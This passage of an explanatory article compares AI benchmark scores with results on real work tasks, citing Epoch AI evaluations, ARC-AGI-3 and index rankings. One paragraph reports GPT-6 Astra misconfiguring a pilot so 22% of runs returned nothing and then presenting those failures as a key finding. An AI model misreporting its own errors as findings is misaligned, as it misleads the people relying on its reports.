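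Training on many varied tasks may help such models cope with new problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a model explores and solves unfamiliar interactive environments. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said the model had become better at this and more efficient at learning how to do it. But OpenAI credits the model as a whole to large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, so we can't tell from its results how much variety contributed. To measure that, a researcher would have to train one copy of a base model on a few environments and another on many, with equal computing power, and compare them in environments new to both.

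High benchmark scores also don't guarantee good results at work. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grades the results by the standards it applies to employees. The October 2026 round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leaders, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average.

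In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra made a mistake that Hochlehnert and colleagues would recognise. It set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

The next month, Epoch tested the successors of both models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

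This gap between benchmark scores and results at work does not by itself show that developers hand-tuned their models to benchmarks. Hong, Burnham and Bye mention that developers sometimes train models to the test, but they also point out that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and the models did worse on open-ended work. A high total on an index can also hide weaknesses in particular fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1, but on software engineering alone Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Comparing results on old benchmarks with results on freshly written problems of the same kind and difficulty would give better evidence of tuning.

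The choice of work tasks can also affect how models rank. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering, so it might have ranked lower on a test of that field alone.
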